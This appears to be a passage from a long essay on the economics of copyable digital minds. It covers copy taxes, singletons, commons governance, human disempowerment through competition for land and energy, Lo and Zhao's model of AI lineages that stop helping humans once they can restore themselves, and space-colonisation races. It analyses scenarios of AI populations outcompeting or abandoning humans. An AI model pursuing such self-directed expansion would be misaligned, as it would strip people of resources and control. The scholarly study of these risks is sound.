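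A registry could enforce the rule by checking each copy's endowment before licensing it. Hidden copies would avoid the check, and a country without the rule could make far more copies with the same wealth. Their cheap work would lower wages elsewhere. Copies with endowments could still live on what they owned, but their share of the world economy would shrink.

### Taxes on copying

If politicians feel they have to act, Hanson advises them to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out. He expects total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads.

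The earlier example of the contract lawyers shows what such a tax could do. Without it, Cal keeps making copies until the lawyers' wage falls to $12,500 a year. If the government charges $12,500 a year for each copy, Cal stops when the wage reaches $25,000. Clients then hire 160,000 lawyers instead of 640,000. The government collects $2 billion a year, but each copy still takes home only $12,500.

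Returning the money to the copies would not help them for long. An equal rebate to every copy would cancel the tax, and Cal would go on copying until the wage fell to $12,500 again. The payments must therefore go to people or lineages in amounts that don't increase when they make more copies. Hanson concedes in a footnote that his version, counted per upload, would tax the poor and pay the relatively rich.

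Whether copying harms others in a way that justifies a tax is a further question. In a July 2000 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, Hal Finney objected that each upload's decision to copy itself lowers the wages of the rest. Hanson replied that he was drawing on a large literature on the economics of population. Economists usually regard a fall in wages as a transfer, since employers save what workers lose. Uploads who own nothing but their ability to work would still be worse off, so the tax is easier to defend as a way of sharing wealth than as a charge for damage. Crowding in an open-access data centre is different, because the copies who lose processing time get nothing for it.

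A tax authority would have the same trouble finding hidden copies as an inspector enforcing a quota, and the tax would give people a new reason to hide them. In the lawyers' case, each hidden copy would save its owner $12,500 a year. Hanson warned in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that stopping businesses from using hidden copies to evade a high minimum wage might take draconian enforcement. Clients could also avoid the tax legally by buying their contracts in a country that did not charge it.

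### Votes and welfare

Some rules would make copying less rewarding without limiting it directly. If every copy had a vote, the growing lineage in the data centre would have 99.9% of the votes and could redistribute the other lineage's property by law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes a copy might have to share their voting power with it. The lineage's 102,400 members would then have 100 votes between them, the same number as at the start.

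Bostrom and Shulman argue that a universal basic income might require limits on reproduction only in the very long run if people reproduce in the ordinary way, but would require them almost immediately with digital minds. The alternative is to fix the payment for each lineage, so that extra copies divide the same sum.

Hidden copying threatens these rules less, because a copy has to come forward to vote or claim an income. The more likely fraud is altering a copy until it can pass as an unrelated person. An electoral office would have to decide how different a copy must be before it deserves its own vote. If one country had strict rules and its neighbour did not, lineages could multiply in the neighbouring country, gain control of its government and use its army or trade policy against the stricter country.

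These rules also penalise copies for a decision they didn't make. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they also think a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them. A copy with a thousandth of a vote could reasonably object that its maker should be penalised instead.

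In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one reader combines several of these ideas by treating each lineage as a single citizen. Each lineage would have one set of votes and one basic income, and would have to support all its copies. Copies that had diverged could become separate citizens, up to a yearly quota that depended on economic growth. Those waiting for citizenship might run very slowly or not at all.

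Another reader asked what would protect copies from abuse if their own lineage had the right to delete them. A third pointed out that lineages that spent less on work and competition would have to defend their resources against those that spent more. The proposer assumed that someone with a monopoly of power would keep order between lineages, and the critic replied that almost any system becomes feasible on that assumption.

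### Bostrom's case for a single authority

Rival countries could weaken all of these rules. Hanson told io9 that if most governments were cautious about the first uploads, the upload economy would grow in the few places that were not, and those places would soon dominate the world. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is his term for a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level.

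He begins with a single country, which could tax minds that do nothing but work and multiply, and subsidise those that also spend resources on things worth having. But unless this policy also maximised the country's output, countries without it would grow faster. Selection would then act on countries instead of on individual minds. Suppose economies of uploads could double every 30 days, as Hanson expects, and one country's rules lengthened its doubling time to 33 days. After nine years, its economy would be a thousandth of the size of a rival's that had started at the same size.

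Leaders who saw this coming might give up the policy well before their country fell behind. Hardin similarly expected some restrained users of a commons to abandon their restraint once they realised they were losing out.

Bostrom doubts that private spending could replace such policies. A million people might all want leisurely, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each might see that their own contribution would make almost no difference. If they all spent their money on something else, such minds could disappear even though everyone wanted them to survive.

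A singleton would have no rivals, so it could adopt policies that reduced output. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of great powers. Bostrom also includes a widely shared moral code, if it ensured its own enforcement. A singleton might interfere little in daily life, and it could leave most fast-copying minds alone as long as others kept enough resources.

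Bostrom also considers what might happen if nobody created a singleton and minds fought over resources instead. Less efficient minds might survive by joining alliances. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, its weaker members would remain safe after it won. But a winning alliance that could enforce its laws on everyone would be a kind of singleton, and war would have been a wasteful way to create it.

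The weak point in Bostrom's argument is the inference that those who grow slowly will lose control. In the ownership example, the restrained lineage falls from half the population to a tenth of a percent but keeps all its computing power. A country with secure borders might likewise keep what it owns as its share of the population shrinks. Bostrom therefore has to assume that fast-growing powers will eventually be able to take what slower ones own, and will do so. That may well be true, but it depends on how easy attack is compared with defence.

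### Three possible safeguards

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence. Assadi uses the spread of farming to show what can happen without any of them. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them. Over thousands of years they displaced or absorbed almost everyone else, although hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome.

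A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban copying that was profitable but harmful. But it would have to be willing to do so and stay in power. Even a government that survived for a million years would rule for only a small fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Independent states might instead limit copying by treaty, as they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To discourage cheating, each state could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement, as some researchers have proposed for climate treaties. States might also jointly build a "treaty bot", a machine to enforce the agreement, though each would have to trust that the others had not tampered with it.

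Software that counts digital minds could be difficult to verify because it might contain a hidden flaw. Contestants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked correct but could give false results. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Better methods for proving what software does would help, but inspectors could still misunderstand what the proof covered.

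If defence were much easier than attack, a lineage could ignore how fast others multiplied. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands faced no competition from farmers before ships could reach them. Digital minds may find such safety harder to achieve. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a hacker could replace a population of digital minds and take over its hardware intact, whereas killing a human population destroys much of what a conqueror might want. This makes attack more tempting, but it does not show that attack would usually succeed.

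Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future if all three conditions failed. Anyone who agrees can multiply the probabilities of the three failures to get a minimum risk of losing that choice. If there is a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that coordination will then fail, and a 70% chance that defence will then fail too, the risk is at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. These percentages are illustrative, and Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. The true risk could be higher, since a world government might exist and still allow unlimited copying.

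### Abuse and lasting mistakes

An authority that could find every hidden copy could probably find every dissident too. Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi quotes Caplan's essay "The Totalitarian Threat", which explains why such a regime might last. The regime would have no foreign rivals to overtake it and no freer country for its subjects to compare it with. It could even make its hold on power more secure by preventing economic and scientific progress, since avoiding all change is easier than judging which changes are dangerous.

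Loyal digital enforcers, like the watchers Shulman warned of, would make this worse. Assadi also mentions Hanson's less sinister worry that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as firms and legal systems seem to do.

Well-meaning rulers could make lasting mistakes too. Suppose a world government allowed only ten billion copies when the available resources could keep a trillion in comfort. Anyone who thinks it is good to create more happy lives would see this as an enormous loss that lasted as long as the limit did. A limit set too high would instead leave everyone at subsistence.

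Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove the will to reverse them. But a fast-growing lineage could easily overturn a limit that is easy to change. A constitution could fix each lineage's share of the votes and let the lineages revise the limit later, though any unfairness in the original shares would be hard to correct.

### What fishers and farmers have managed

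People have often protected shared resources without a powerful central authority. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom criticises Hardin for offering only two options, socialism and private enterprise. Many scholars and policymakers used his argument to justify central government control, and portrayed the users of a commons as unable to change their situation. Hardin later limited his prediction of ruin to an "unmanaged" commons.

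Assadi describes one of Ostrom's examples, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, spaced so that the boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers themselves watched for cheating. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land from overuse for centuries without relying on the state.

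Central control has sometimes done worse than local rules. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their land and water. Local users' rules lost their legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to monitor the resources themselves.

The lineages in one data centre could adopt a system much like Alanya's. They could agree on a fixed number of copies, take turns on the fastest processors and check one another's use in a public log. The operator could keep outsiders from opening accounts. This wouldn't require a world government, or even private ownership of the processors.

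Ostrom's examples are less reassuring about larger and faster populations. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, found that local arrangements had lasted for centuries where communities were stable and protected from outside forces, but often failed when conditions changed rapidly. Alanya's fishers took about a year to rotate through all their places. In that time, a digital population that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold. A local agreement also doesn't limit copying elsewhere. The lineages in a well-run data centre might keep their agreement for years, only for a more crowded centre to outbid them for replacement chips.

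## What happens to humans who need the same inputs

Digital populations could outbid humans in the same way for land and electricity, even if the two don't compete for chips. Suppose a town of 10,000 people grows by 1% a year next to a data centre where the number of copies doubles every month. The copies like the townspeople and would never attack them, but they need more server halls and power. How the town fares depends on which inputs both populations need and who owns them.

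| Input | What humans use it for | What digital minds use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Farms, homes | Data centres, solar panels |
| Energy | Heating, transport, farming | Computing, cooling |
| Copper, steel | Houses, vehicles | Power lines, machinery |
| Money | Buying all of these | Buying all of these |
| Human attention | Care, teaching, company | Repairs, supervision, custom |
| Food, clean air | Staying alive | Nothing |
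| Advanced processors | Phones, AI services | Running and copying |

At first the overlap between human and AI needs may matter little. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, point out that most of the scarce materials AI needs, such as silicon, are of little interest to people. Humans would therefore gain more from AI's work than they lost through higher prices. As the digital population grew, it would compete harder for land and energy, until many people could no longer afford them.

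Humans can lose the inputs they need without anyone intending it. Suppose a field earns its owner $1,000 a year from wheat but would earn $5,000 from solar panels that power a data centre. The owner puts up the panels. As other owners do the same, food becomes scarcer, and its price rises until wheat earns as much as electricity. People who can pay the higher price still eat. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hardly anyone can afford food, so farming ends and most of the remaining humans die. The scenario also includes pollution that poisons people but does not affect machines, so the machines would not benefit from preventing it.

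People can end up with less even when total output rises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people who cannot afford necessities in an economy that is getting richer overall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) subtracts the resources that AI agents absorb from what remains for people. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 but agents absorbed 950, people who used to have all 100 would be left with 50. The paper also describes a stable case, in which output grows fast enough to cover both the agents' costs and a large rise in human consumption.

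### How owners could grow rich

Humans who own a scarce input gain from the same price rise that hurts those who have to buy it. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that copying uploads would lower wages but increase total wealth. People who owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer.

Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year from work and $40,000 from property. In Hanson's later model of the whole economy, total output grew 15-fold in six years while output per worker fell to an eighth of its earlier level. If wages followed output per worker and property income followed total output, this person would then earn $7,500 from work and $600,000 from property. Someone with the same job and no property would earn only $7,500. The calculation assumes that humans save enough to own the new factories and computers as well as the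 old ones.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly predicts that if humans still own the capital, their total income "would grow astronomically", even though they no longer earn wages. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, adds that people can own machines and land in a way they cannot own workers, so whoever produces such assets can usually control them.

People with no property might live on charity or redistribution, according to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book. The notes also quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects the rich to pay well for personal services, such as a doctor who acts mainly as a therapist, friend and coach. But those wages would come out of property owners' income, so they too depend on humans keeping their property.

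Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, offers a simple model in which ownership decides who survives:

Y = T^α × (aH + bM)^(1 − α)

Y is output, and T is land and anything else in fixed supply. There are H humans, who each do a units of work, and M machine workers, who each do b. Suppose α is 0.5, there are 100 units of land, and a machine does ten times as much work as a human. Humans and machines each need one unit of output to subsist. In the long run, the model gives:

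| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Income per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Humans, who keep their number at 100 | 100 | 240 | 2.6 |
| Humans, who multiply until they reach subsistence | 278 | 222 | 1 |
| Machines | 0 | 1,000 | – |

Once machines arrive, people cannot live on wages. Each human needs 1 unit. When 100 humans own the land, each gets 2.5 units from rent and 0.1 from work. When machines own it, a human could earn only 0.05 units.

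Korinek concludes that if machines keep improving, the human population shrinks towards zero unless humans own everything in fixed supply, machines have no use for the fixed resources that humans live on, or machines need something that only human labour can produce. In the example, humans don't need to own everything to survive. If they permanently kept a tenth of the land, they could support about 50 people, almost entirely on rent, and more as the machines improved.

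### Keeping the land

Many people own little besides their ability to work, the asset that loses value. Hanson suggests letting them exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, but he suspects that some would not and would later ask politicians to fix their mistake. A land tax could fund such help. Korinek and Stiglitz note that this tax does not discourage production, since nobody produces land. The owner whose field now earns $5,000 could pay $3,000 in tax to help people who can no longer afford bread and still have twice the old income.

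Owners also need the digital population to respect their claims. Hanson thinks uploads would probably do so if they lived, worked and borrowed alongside humans. He compares them to short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because some of their best friends are tall and nobody knows which group would be next. He warns that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise. Yet one of Korinek's exceptions is a world where machines have no property rights. Barring machines from owning anything to protect humans could therefore give the machines their best reason to overthrow that rule.

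*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans living off AI labour to the landowning aristocracies that dominated almost all societies before the Industrial Revolution. Those aristocracies lost their position within a century or two, and the essay predicts that humans will lose theirs even if the rule of law survives. The comparison is better evidence that owners would lose power than that they would starve, because a family can stop running a country and still own a farm.

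Even humans with secure property rights may sell their land. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that AI systems might be more patient than humans and earn more from the same resources. If a plot earns $3,000 a year for a human and $10,000 for an AI, then at 5% interest it is worth $60,000 to the human and $200,000 to the AI. The human may sell it, spend the money and leave nothing to their children. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider banning such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation", and giving people permanent rights to a flow of energy. The ban would protect later generations, but it would prevent current owners from making sales they want to make.

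Human owners who have children also dilute their shares, but far more slowly than copies do. During a boom like the one Hanson expects, people could not have children fast enough for dilution to matter. Once economic growth stopped, a population growing 1% a year would take about seven centuries to cut each share to a thousandth of its original size.

*Superintelligence 18* quotes Bostrom's picture of most humans as very poor "idle rentiers", surrounded by technology they cannot afford. It argues that humans with some capital would do well unless others took it or they multiplied too much, and that these risks do not seem so large. That is reasonable for the first few generations, but over centuries humans would need institutions that keep protecting them as they become a smaller minority.

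### Helping humans as insurance

AI lineages that spend resources on helping humans have fewer left to support copies, so selection may reduce goodwill towards humans as it reduces restraint. Lo and Zhao ask whether helping humans could instead make an AI lineage grow faster.

In this model, each AI instance is either "aligned", meaning it helps humans, for example by providing public-health services, or "self-directed", meaning it puts all its resources into creating more instances. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to help, so in normal times it leaves fewer successors than a self-directed one.

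The instances in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop them all. Such a failure occurs with probability p in each cycle of training and deployment. Humans then restore some of the instances, favouring those that helped. If humans judge this perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, only the helpful instances return.

Suppose helping costs 10% and shocks occur once every 20 cycles on average. The table compares lineages after 19 normal cycles and one shock, counting as 100 the size that a lineage reaches before the shock if it never helps:

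| Instances that help | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 83 | 8 |
| 25% | 62 | 15 |
| 50% | 38 | 19 |
| 75% | 23 | 17 |
| All | 14 | 14 |

The lineage whose instances never help grows fastest and then loses everything. The one in which half the instances help ends up largest because it gives up some growth for protection against total loss. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation with the same growth penalty and shock rate, starting with six equally common types, and the half-helpful type eventually became the most common.

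### When helping stops paying

Humans make mistakes, and AI systems may learn to recover without them. With both included, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

Here s is the accuracy of human judgement, so humans restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A is the lineage's capacity to restore instances, and H is the humans' capacity, both per instance. If the result is negative, no instances help, and if it is above 1, they all do.

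The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term reduces this value because humans restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and the last term reduces it further because the lineage can restore instances itself. With the same cost and shock rate as before, 90% accuracy lowers the favoured share from 50% to 38%, and 80% accuracy lowers it to 18%.

Below a certain accuracy, helping disappears altogether. It also disappears, even if humans judge perfectly, once the lineage's own capacity reaches a certain fraction of theirs. For a 10% cost, these thresholds are:

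| Average time between shocks | Accuracy needed if AI cannot restore itself | AI capacity that ends helping, relative to humans' |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cycles | 74% | 53% |
| 50 cycles | 86% | 20% |
| 100 cycles | 92% | 10% |

Making AI systems more reliable weakens their incentive to help, because a lineage that seldom fails has less need for protection against failure. The change may be abrupt if a lineage can spend resources on its own backups. Selection favours helping while it gives more protection than backups would for the same resources, and eliminates it entirely once backups give more.

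A growing AI population has a similar effect even if its technology does not improve. Suppose humans have enough capacity to restore 1,000 instances after a shock, and the AI population can restore one in twenty of its instances itself. With perfect accuracy, a 10% cost and a shock every 20 cycles, the favoured share is:

| AI instances | Share that helps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 26% |
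| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,600 | 0 |

Each instance receives less human support as the AI population grows, but the population's own capacity grows with its numbers. Starting from 1,000 instances, it takes fewer than three and a half doublings to reach the point where helping humans no longer benefits the AI population. If the population can keep growing without humans, it eventually stops helping them permanently. If it cannot, shocks keep reducing its numbers, and it may start helping again.

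This dilution occurs only if humans have to restore copies one by one, for example by replacing broken machines. A single software patch can restore every copy, so its value to each copy doesn't fall as the number of copies grows. Lo and Zhao assume this kind of repair elsewhere in the paper.

Humans could also reward helpful instances in normal times. If judgments of who helped are right 90% of the time and helping takes 10% of an instance's normal income, a reward worth 12.5% of that income would be enough to make helping worthwhile for every instance. But the total reward would rise with the number of instances, and someone would have to put effort into judging them. When everyone shares the benefit equally, selection in the model favours humans who leave that work to others.

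### Whether some help is enough

Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it. Both effects become stronger as AI instances outnumber humans. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, more than half the instances must help for humans to thrive in the long run. If dilution ends all helping and AI can outgrow humans without human support, the human population falls towards zero.

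In this model, an AI population that cannot restore itself does not drive humans to extinction. As the human population falls, it can repair less, so later shocks shrink the AI population and humans can recover. This dependence gives humans some protection even when it does not make AI helpful enough.

To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions for lineages that cannot restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 36.4% when humans gave helpful instances a reward worth 20% of normal income. Without that reward, it rose to 99.7% when shocks were more frequent, helping took fewer resources, human judgement was better and the required share was lower. Nobody has measured how often such shocks occur or how strongly AI affects the size of the human population, so these figures are not forecasts.

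The model also leaves out prices, land and electricity. It assumes that self-directed AI harms humans rather than deriving that harm from competition for inputs. It usually assumes that AI behaviour adapts immediately to whatever selection favours, although in one set of simulations the median time to get close to the favoured behaviour was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations.

The insurance argument is also weaker for copies of one model, because it needs some instances to help while others do not, and copies tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic's agents did. Lo and Zhao find that if a whole lineage acts alike, selection favours either full helping or none, and helping disappears at a lower level of autonomy. Operators may also restore whatever systems earn them money, and these need not be good for people in general.

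### Who would benefit most from the inputs

Even a kind and impartial allocator might give humans very little. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans could. Such minds would need no food or medicine, and their designers might give them longer and more intense pleasures than evolution gave people. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The allocator must then choose between one month of human life and a total of 120 months of digital life.

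An allocator who cared only about total welfare would give everything to the digital minds once humans were no longer useful. Less extreme principles can also leave humans with too little. If a government divides $10 billion equally among a million people, each gets $10,000. If 99 million digital minds are added with an equal claim, each recipient gets $100, which might be plenty for a digital mind but not for a human.

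Some moral theories hold that people have no duty to give away all they own, and that others may not take it from them. This protects human owners but does less for people who depend on public support. Another view is that morality requires us to make existing people happy but doesn't require us to create new happy people. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further and argues that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. The last two arguments are about whether to create digital minds, so they have little force once the minds exist.

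Humans might also favour their own community, as states favour their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppression. They add that digital advisers and co-workers might belong to our communities more than distant strangers do. A theory that bases each side's share on its bargaining power would favour humans only while they remained powerful.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich if total resources grew enormously. After millionfold growth, the human share would be 100 times everything people have now, but after tenfold growth it would be only a thousandth.

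Humans would also need some assurance that the majority would keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. But they ask whether it is fair to design minds to agree, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to have particular loyalties.

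## Whether expansion into space removes the competition

A bargain that leaves humans 0.01% of everything is generous only if the total grows enormously, and nearly all the matter and energy for that growth lies beyond Earth. Expansion into space might also end the competition, because some of the copies in a full data centre could move to another star whose energy nobody is using.

Repeated doubling would quickly use up the stars within reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, counts roughly 10^10 stars in the galaxy and 10^22 in the part of the universe that ships could ever reach. A population that has filled the surroundings of one star needs only 33 more doublings to fill the galaxy and 73 to fill the reachable universe. At one doubling a month, 73 doublings take about six years. Ships could not carry copies outwards nearly that fast, because the volume they can reach grows at most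 as the cube of time.

Emigration also does little for those who stay behind. If a full data centre holds 1,000 copies that double every month, 1,000 must leave every month to prevent crowding. Even travelling at almost the speed of light, the first group would take four years to reach the nearest star, and about 50 more groups would have left by then. Slower growth only postpones the crowding. According to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial civilisations, relatively low rates of growth could fill the galaxy within a few million years, even if its inhabitants took planets and stars apart to build more homes.

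Space is more promising for a lineage that limits its own numbers, since one star could support it for billions of years. But the lineage would have to reach an unclaimed star before faster rivals did.

### A race between seeds

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how such a race would affect its participants. He treats space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed is a ship that carries what it needs to start a colony. It lands at an oasis, builds an industry and launches new seeds. Many of these break down or hit something on the way, and the survivors do the same at oases further out. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, especially against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first seed to land gets it.

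The number of new colonies that each colony produces, on average, is:

G = R(s)/(C × A)

Here R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If the seeds fly a distance x at speed v, the lineage advances at an average speed of:

x/(s + x/v)

Colonists can advance faster by leaving sooner or by sending their seeds faster or further, but each of these lowers G, the average number of seeds from each oasis that survive. A lineage dies out if G falls below 1. If G is above 1, the lineage has seeds to spare, and a rival could pull ahead by giving up that surplus to leave a little earlier or fly a little further. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, with G equal to 1, so that only one seed per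 oasis survives on average, however many it launches.

Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten die in every ten light-years. The other figures below are invented too:

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 light-years | 14.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 18.8% |
| 150 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 17.4% |
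| 200 | 20,000 | 43 light-years | 15.0% |

Colonists who stay 100 years at each oasis advance fastest. They leave when their colony's growth begins to slow, and they lose 999 of every 1,000 seeds. Colonists who stay 50 years longer at each oasis would take about 4,200 more years to cover 10,000 light-years, and would find the best oases already occupied.

The race also affects how colonists spend their resources. If the risk of death in flight is constant, making seeds twice as tough greatly reduces the number a colony needs. In the example, 32 such seeds are as useful as 1,000 ordinary ones, so a colony would spend up to 32 times the resources on each. Spending on comfort or on the oasis's long-term future would slow the lineage down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

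Colonists at the front have no more to spare than a population at subsistence, even though the oases ahead of them are empty. Their colonies grow enormously, but deaths in flight cancel the growth. Selection favours those who use any surplus to travel faster, so more room does not make the colonists richer.

### What agreement could change, and when

Hanson's result requires inherited differences in preferences and many generations, the same conditions that could wear down restraint on Earth. It also requires colonists to act independently and technology to have stopped improving. He used the model partly to ask whether aliens might already have passed through our region. They could have left most starlight unused if collecting it was too slow to help them keep up with the front.

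In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He notes that the race might never start if a strong, stable central government kept all colonists' preferences nearly the same for a million years and they wanted to expand slowly. Such a government would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

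Such a government would have to act early. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, the government can send forces with more resources and better technology after colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows, the colonists have equally good technology and a head start. The farther away they get, the more easily they can dodge long-range weapons, and eventually neither threats nor rewards from home affect what they do.

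The regions behind the front might be much better places to live. Hanson notes that a colony could leave a few settlers behind when it launched its seeds, with almost no loss of speed. The settlers could fill their own oasis and then the deserted ones nearby. He assumes that invaders would lose more than they gained by taking over an occupied oasis, so the settlers could keep what they had. Selection at the front only weakly opposes leaving settlers behind, and it has little influence over how they live. They might build a comfortable civilisation, or copy themselves until they were as poor as the colonists who had moved on.

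### Fewer and longer jumps

If ships can travel far enough in one flight, selection has little time to act. Sandberg describes a model that he and Stuart Armstrong published in 2013, in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then builds others to settle the stars around it, and the process takes only a few generations.

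In the example above, by contrast, colonists moving 30 light-years at a time would need more than 3,300 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. If one lineage left 1% more descendants than another in each generation, its size relative to its rival would grow about 250-trillion-fold over those generations, but only 2% over two generations. In his 2008 essay, Hanson rules out long jumps by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Nobody can yet test which assumption is right.

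A race might still waste resources even without many generations of selection. Sandberg calculates how much extra speed they can buy. Suppose a civilisation can turn matter entirely into energy. It makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is then √(1 − f²):

| Matter made into probes | Speed (% of light speed) | Time to travel 100 light-years |
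|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43.6% | 229 years |
| 50% | 86.6% | 115 years |
| 10% | 99.5% | 100.5 years |
| 1% | 99.995% | 100.005 years |

Going from the third row to the fourth saves about six months but reduces the number of probes by nine-tenths. Dust also becomes more dangerous at higher speeds, which gives racers another reason to stop accelerating. Sandberg concludes that settling space need not waste a significant share of its resources. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* does not estimate what share the colonists would burn.

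Even after all the racers are travelling as fast as they can, they may still send more probes. Each extra probe gives its sender another chance to win, since a rival's might fail on the way, and Sandberg notes that this could use up any quantity of resources. He also warns that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of up to 10^30, because computers in the far future could run in a much colder universe, where erasing each bit takes less energy.

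With few generations, the outcome depends mostly on each group's starting resources. The richer group can send probes to all the same places as its rival, only faster. The poorer group might win by launching in secret or by gathering nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group has only enough resources for a direct flight of 361 years, but if it settles nearby space first and uses the resources there for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could do the same, so this strategy works only if the richer group makes a mistake.

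### Happy lives or bare expansion

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. If the Locusts always won, there would be little point in hoping for a better use of the stars.

Shulman thought the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would spread almost equally fast. A probe needs a huge store of information to navigate, repair itself and build more probes, and an instruction to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to that store. Because the information would be a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instruction might slow the probe by just a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light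 covers in about four days. Differences in the spacing of stars and collisions with debris would matter far more.

The Locusts' advantage of one trillionth would decide a race that went on forever, but they would run out of places to go before it mattered. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any ship from here to reach.

To keep up with the Locusts, the Eudaimonians must imitate them at first. They would use resources to expand faster wherever this let them claim more than they used, and start creating happy lives only when little was left to claim. An even split of the reachable universe would then leave them with up to half of what they could have had alone.

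Shulman's figures are guesses, but his main point does not depend on their exact values: postponing happiness slows expansion much less than pursuing it along the way. Restrained lineages on Earth face the same choice when they consider copying as fast as their rivals until the rivalry ends. The probes would have to preserve their purpose for billions of years, though error checks could prevent accidental changes. Postponing happiness would lose much of its appeal if the probes were conscious and suffered during the race.

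### Borrowing a rival's strategy

The Eudaimonians' plan is an example of a more general idea. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes this idea for humans competing with an AI that does not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use a matching one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

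If the assumption is true, good values are not a handicap. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Christiano cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that treats the humans as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total.

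The assumption might fail if humans care less than the AI about the distant future. Christiano thinks this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. If humans spent half their resources on themselves and then competed as hard as the AI, their share would fall only from 99% to 98%. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the post, doubted that the loss would happen only once. If humans spent half their remaining resources on ten occasions while the AI spent nothing, their share would fall to about 9%.

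Dai also pointed out that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI assistant that defers to them may copy their errors instead. Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an AI that did not share their goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

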